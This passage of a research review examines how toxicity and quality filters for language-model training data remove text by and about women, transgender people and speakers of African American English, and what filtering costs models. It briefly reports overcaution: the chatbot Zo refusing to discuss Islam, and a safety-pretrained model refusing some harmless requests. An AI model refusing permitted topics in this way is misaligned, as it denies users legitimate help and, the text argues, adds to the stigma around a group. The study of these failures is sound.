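| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity Check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
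| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Three of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers clearly support the paper's main claim, that filters affect women most and that these two types of filter always remove mentions of women at a higher rate. Perspective does not support it, because its rates are the same for post-colonial women and men, and the gap between Western women and men amounts to about four mentions per sample. HateBase's rates are higher for women within each origin, but it removed a slightly smaller share of mentions of Western women than of post-colonial men.

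The two quality filters removed more mentions of men and far more text. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the rates in the table, the C4 blocklist lowers that share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText quality filter raises it to 24.7%. Using both would probably leave women with a larger share of mentions than in the raw web text.

Some of the gap in the harm filters comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, though it was not among the top five before filtering. Many developers would want to remove those pages, but other removals are harder to defend. The phrases "married to" and "of white" were among the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list, and "married to" could appear in almost any biography. The method requires a Wikidata entry for each person, so it does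 not measure how the filters affect women who are not well known.

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers groups as well as named people. It tested four filters and three guard models on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. HateBase flagged fewer sentences with transgender mentions (3.5%) than with cisgender mentions (5.7%) because its list has no terms for transgender people.

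The team calculated these figures only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary text. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 20 of 1,000 about cisgender people, and the blocklist catches 8 of the 10 and 10 of the 20. It then removes 80% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 50% of those about cisgender people, but 0.8% and 1.0%, respectively, of all the sentences about them. The published gap may well reflect a real difference in removal rates for ordinary text, but it can't establish one.

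Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged, including one that called a young lesbian and an African American drag queen the most compelling characters in a story. The 88.5% probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed.

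The audit also found gaps in what the filters caught. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. About a third of Llama Guard's unsafe ratings concerned privacy, which none of the four filters was designed to detect.

### Quality does not stand in for safety

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that two quality filters were less likely to remove sentences flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier than other sentences. A developer might expect the opposite, since encyclopaedias and newspapers contain little abuse. Their Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% of the flagged ones (the paper's text implies 6.5%, which would make the difference larger). The OpenWebText filter, which favours pages resembling those linked from popular Reddit posts, removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones.

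One explanation is that serious writing about slavery, sex or crime uses many of the words on the lists. The result shows that a quality score can't replace a check for harm, but not how much abuse the quality filters let through, because some of the surviving sentences were probably harmless. The *Apertus* developers relied on quality scores instead of such a check when they left two educational collections out of their toxicity filtering, although they used a different kind of quality classifier.

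Quality filters also remove much more text than toxicity filters do. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured how much text remained after the steps used to build DCLM-Baseline, a prominent open corpus. Rule-based cleaning left 13% of the original pool, and duplicate removal and a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%. How a filter defines good writing can therefore change a corpus more than a list of offensive words does.

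### Whose writing counts as good

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from ordinary web pages, then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and compared the scores with census data.

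Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest: the average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, for example. The combined effect was larger. By the team's estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

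Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9, so a short, chatty forum reply would score lower for both reasons.

The team also tested convergent validity by comparing the filter with other judgements of quality. It scored reliable and unreliable news sources about equally. Its scores for English-language exam essays correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended mostly on which question the candidate had answered. It rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues note that exams and prizes have biases too, but a general measure of quality ought to agree with some of them.

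*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. A filter trained to give high scores to pages linked from Reddit put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. The filters based on a reference collection mostly gave higher scores to pages on subjects that the collection covered. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but a country's wealth had no significant effect.

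One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The team had expected organisations to lose fewer because they can afford editors, but many of their pages are short or consist of product lists. This result is compatible with the penalty for "I" and "you" in school newspapers, because every text there is an article.

Language filters had a clear geographic bias. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages also contained text in another language, and in others the software mistook local names for foreign text. Lucy and colleagues still found lower English scores for Asian pages after accounting for topic and length.

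Newer quality filters learn from a language model's ratings of educational value instead of from a reference collection, but they also respond to style. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping their information. Scores rose on all three classifiers they tested. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. About 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted.

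Clear organisation can make a text more educational, so not all of the rise is an error. The ratings used for training also seem too high. When master's students rated 100 pages by the same written criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap may be smaller on typical pages, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

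### What audits cannot show about closed corpora

All these audits rely on public text and on filters that researchers could download or rebuild. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide neither for their current models, and results from public filters are a poor substitute because filters differ so much. On the same text, the C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and Perspective removed 0.13%. From the fact that a company filters for toxicity, one can therefore infer almost nothing about how much it removes or which groups' mentions it removes.

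Even an open corpus may not show everything that filters removed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that blocks 4.6 million web domains, and scores other addresses by the words in them, before it extracts any text. *FineWeb2* (2025) also starts from pages already filtered with a blocklist of adult sites. Auditors who start with the extracted text will miss any sex-education or LGBTQ site that such a list blocks by mistake.

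Testing a finished model does not show what the filters removed. If a chatbot writes African American English (AAE) badly, the cause could be a filter, a lack of AAE on the web or later training that rewarded mainstream English. A company could check whether its filters are the cause without releasing its corpus. It would need to have qualified readers check the dialect of each document in a sample and judge whether it is harmful, then run its filters on the sample and publish the error rates for each dialect.

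## Training experiments and evidence of harm to people

An audit shows which pages a filter removes but not what a model loses without them, so researchers train models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text and compare the results. Most of these experiments use models with fewer than two billion parameters, far smaller than today's commercial models.

### Filtering with Perspective and asking people about the result

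In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a Perspective threshold. The last two columns of the table show how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
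|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Perspective both filtered the text and scored the models, so these figures alone prove little. The team therefore had people rate 300 continuations for each method it tested, with at least three ratings per continuation. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic, which shows that filtering reduced abuse despite the tool's flaws.

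After the strongest corrections, however, people judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Most flags tend to be false alarms when real toxicity is rare. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score would increasingly be training the model not to mention gay people.

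Perspective also gave a misleading comparison of dialects. When prompted with tweets, the most heavily filtered model produced a continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of the tweets in AAE and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity in both dialects when they rated 100 continuations for each.

To see what filtering cost, Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly. For each token, it is

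loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The strictest filter raised the model's average loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be. On C4 as a whole, the model trained on filtered data predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering also raised the loss by different amounts across groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for text about the women. Text about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than text about European Americans before filtering, but its loss rose the most of any ethnic group. Filtering also widened the gap between AAE tweets and white-aligned English, which had losses of 5.53 and 4.77 before filtering. At those losses, the model gave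 the correct next token less than half as much probability in AAE tweets, on average.

The strictest filter's choice of documents probably contributed to the higher loss. The filter also left much less text to learn from, which could have raised the loss by itself, but the team saw no sign of overfitting, and a general shortage of text would not obviously worsen predictions about women more than predictions about men.

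A small increase in loss can hide a large change in what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that check a model's output. If such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose the filter accepts only one in ten passages about women but all passages on other subjects. The loss on a 100-token passage about women rises by at most 0.023 per token, which few researchers would notice, yet people reading the model's output would see far fewer passages about women. A small gap in loss is therefore not evidence that the filter is fair, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

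### Correcting a finished model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways to make GPT-2 medium less toxic after pretraining. The first trained it further on harmless comments. Two others steered its choice of words, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a smaller language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. All four used the Civil Comments dataset to define toxicity.

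The team measured the damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher perplexity means worse predictions. Steering with the classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The two sets contained different tweets, so differences in subject may explain some of the gap. The comparison with AAE is better controlled because each AAE tweet had an equivalent in white-aligned English, and perplexity again rose more on the AAE versions.

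Stronger correction made the inequality worse. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. When the researchers strengthened the correction that used a second language model, perplexity on AAE became almost 400 times as high as on white-aligned English. Few developers would release such a model, but the trend matters to anyone deciding how much correction to apply.

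Crowdworkers then compared the corrected models' continuations with the original model's. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they reduced relevance, fluency and style more for AAE prompts than for the other prompts. One AAE prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and a corrected model continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The crowdworkers may not have known AAE well, but that should, if anything, have made them favour continuations in standard English.

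Xu and colleagues attribute the unequal damage to labels in the training data that associate toxicity with AAE and identity words. This fits the labelling experiments of 2019, but they did not test corrected labels. They also note that models adjusted on comments tend to do worse on tweets of any kind. The experiment therefore shows that detoxifying the models caused the unequal damage, while the role of label errors is a well-supported inference.

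### What a perfect filter would also take away

Better measurement can't prevent every harm from filtering. In the invented corpus described earlier, the filter wrongly removed 1,900 harmless documents in variety B, missed 400 toxic ones and correctly removed 600. A perfect filter would keep the 1,900 harmless documents and remove all 1,000 toxic ones. If a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it, the perfect filter would damage that ability more than the faulty one would.

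Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, provide the most detailed evidence of this drawback. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To test how well the models could recognise toxic text, they trained each one further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on a version of C4 that was not filtered with the blocklist. "Recognition" covers four test sets, and "toxic output" combines three tests scored by Perspective.

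| Filter | Documents kept | Recognition | Toxic output | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Perspective, above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Perspective, above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Perspective, above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| C4 blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | Not reported |

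Heavier filtering reduced toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxicity. The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced recognition by 5.2%. Many developers would accept that trade-off in a chatbot, but perhaps not in a model meant to moderate a forum. The loss was concentrated in DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's fourth round, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, whose hostile statements are mostly polite.

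These figures cannot fully separate the harm from removing abuse from the harm caused by measuring it badly. Perspective also flags reclaimed slurs and criticism that quotes hate, and a model may need examples of both to learn to distinguish abuse from other text. The best evidence that real abuse is useful for training is in the table's first row, where removing some of the *least* toxic text improved recognition. The team trained only one model for most settings, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

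In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added abusive text to training data instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture, and they trained each version twice. The table compares models trained without 4chan text and with 10% of it. Perspective scored their output on *ToxiGen* prompts from 0 to 100.

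| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction in the table worked better on it. Steering here means shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. That works best when the direction is distinct from those for other features, so the researchers defined the entanglement of a feature i as

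Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy model, entanglement fell as examples of a rare feature became more common. In Olmo-1B, the researchers checked whether simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations, and found that they did so slightly more accurately after training with 4chan text.

Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger increase than in the clean model. When more than 10% of the training data was 4chan text, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The researchers also attacked the steered models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

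Li and colleagues' experiment also has a measurement problem, because it used a text's source as a proxy for its toxicity, treating C4 as clean and 4chan as toxic. But 4chan contains slang, jokes and harmless arguments too, so some of the benefit of adding it may come from informal conversation. Adding abuse from 4chan would not restore the AAE and reclaimed slurs that filters remove, because that abuse is mostly what outsiders say about the groups who use this language.

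### The case for filtering

Developers still have reason to filter web text, because even small amounts of unsafe text can affect a model's behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared three models trained on harmless data with versions whose training data also included a small proportion of unsafe examples. Unsafe behaviour increased on all three tests for every model. For the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 32.0% to 40.7% on one test and from 62.0% to 86.0% on another. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the result does not depend on Perspective.

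A better instrument can also reduce the damage from filtering. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, replaced the question of which words a page contains with the question of what might plausibly follow it. They wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as white supremacist claims. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then estimated how likely each phrase t was to follow the opening of a document d:

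score(d) = the highest value of log p(t | d) for any trigger phrase t

In principle, this can detect hostility expressed without hostile words. A statement that immigrants ruin neighbourhoods follows more naturally from the remark about "those families" than from the praise for the singer.

The team trained models with 355 million parameters on text filtered either by a blocklist alone or by the blocklist followed by this method. The combination produced lower maximum toxicity, as measured by Perspective, and better results on two standard language modelling tests than the blocklist alone. A model trained on unfiltered text did best on both tests.

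The filter performed much less well on individual documents. Eleven people from Cohere, the team's company, read a sample. Of the documents the filter proposed to remove, 9.43% were harmful, 5.86% explained or opposed harmful views, and 83.16% were otherwise harmless. Of those it proposed to keep, 0.66% were harmful. If the proposed removals were the top tenth of documents, as the paper suggests, the filter would catch about 61% of harmful documents, but roughly nine in ten removals would be mistakes. Ngo and colleagues removed only 3.7% of the actual corpus, using a stricter cutoff, so the share of mistakes there may have been lower.

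Trigger phrases about politics also found harmful text more effectively than those about sexism or homophobia, so the method probably protected women and gay people less. A developer can rewrite the phrases, but would have to check each group separately to know whether that helped.

Another approach keeps the information in a harmful page but changes how the page presents it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with explanations and context. For example, the model turned a caption for a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The study also added examples of refusals and tags marking unsafe passages. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full set of measures cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused some harmless requests.

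Rewriting a wrongly flagged page does less damage than removing it because the facts survive, though the writer's voice may be lost. For example, if the classifier wrongly flagged "She be killing it every damn time", a rewrite in standard English could keep the praise but lose the dialect. Maini and colleagues used the higher of two classifiers' harm scores for each text to miss less unsafe material, but this tends to increase false positives.

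Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when a model first saw the rewritten text and refusals. Their models also had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary text generation, the safest models before any further training were those that saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe, but it also never saw the rewritten text or refusals. The comparison therefore shows that filtering alone is worse than filtering combined with rewritten text and refusals. It doesn't show whether filtering is worse than no filtering, because it included no model trained on unfiltered text.

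The benefit of filtering also depends on what a developer wants to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats gave lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge, even when people tampered with the model. Filtering did not seem to protect as well against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A likely reason is that a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words but cannot easily reconstruct detailed technical facts it never read.

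Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sensitive personal information and sexually explicit or other unsuitable content before training, then conducting separate safety training. Its developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms, which would at least make it easier to tell what each filter measures.

### From models to people

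The evidence becomes weaker the closer it comes to showing harm to people. In the table, "experiment" means researchers changed one thing and compared the results, "observed" means they recorded what existing systems or users did, and "inferred" means the link is plausible but nobody has directly tested it.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Information about dialect changes how labellers judge AAE | Experiment |
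| Filters remove a larger share of AAE pages | Observed in C4 |
| Filtering makes a model predict AAE disproportionately badly | Experiment, on a small model |
| AAE speakers get poorer service because of filtering | Inferred |
| Speakers change their language or stop using the tool | Observed for other causes, inferred for filtering |
| Filters miss politely worded abuse | Observed |
| More toxic training text makes an uncorrected model more toxic | Experiment, on small models |
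| Abuse that filters missed reaches readers and hurts them | Inferred |

The clearest evidence of how poor service affects AAE speakers comes from speech recognition. In tests of five systems on recordings from five American cities, the average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive* (Mengesha, Sublewski and Tuennerman, 2021) examined the psychological and behavioural effects of such errors on African Americans. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) interviewed AAE speakers about language technologies more generally and found that many put effort into changing how they spoke so that the technology would work. Research in this area also reports miscommunication and loss of trust.

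The gap in those speech tests came from how the systems processed sound, not from text filters, since it was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The studies of users show how people respond when a system handles their language badly, whatever the reason. Xu and colleagues predicted the same response to detoxified chatbots, that AAE speakers would have to switch to white-aligned English, but they tested models, not users.

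*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that models' poorer understanding of AAE would be particularly unfair in health care, including mental health. The paper infers this from differences in performance and does not document patients receiving worse advice. Experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models suggested harsher verdicts for AAE speakers, also raise concern, but they do not show whether filtering contributed.

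People who don't use the technology themselves can also lose some of their audience. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) studied programs that identify the language of a tweet, like those that pipelines use to select English pages. It argues that when such tools fail on a group's language, its members find it harder to reach an audience, and everyone else misses their information and opinions. For instance, if a filter deletes the greeting to "other queer families", a chatbot's users lose an example of ordinary queer life without being able to notice.

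Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but refused to discuss Islam. They argue that such refusals can add to the stigma around a group and affect its members' health. The refusal to discuss Islam was observed, but its effect on Muslim users is an inference.

Nobody has traced abusive text from a web page that filters missed, through a model, to a reader. Stranisci and colleagues found 2,948 sentences that passed all four filters they tested but that MD-Judge, a guard model, placed in its category for toxicity and harmful representation. These were about 1% of the sentences that no filter flagged, and MD-Judge may have misclassified some of them. The experiments with 4chan text make it plausible that a model could learn from those that are toxic, but later training may suppress what it learned. The same gap exists for privacy. Detectors miss some groups'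 names more often, and models can repeat private details, but no study described here shows that a missed name led to someone being harmed.

Restoring more AAE to the training data would not necessarily satisfy the people who speak it. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), a study of Black Americans' experiences with AI writing tools, describes a tension between tools that leave out Black language and culture and tools that try to imitate them. Much of the AAE in C4 was probably not written by native speakers, so a model trained on more of it could produce AAE that reads as mockery.
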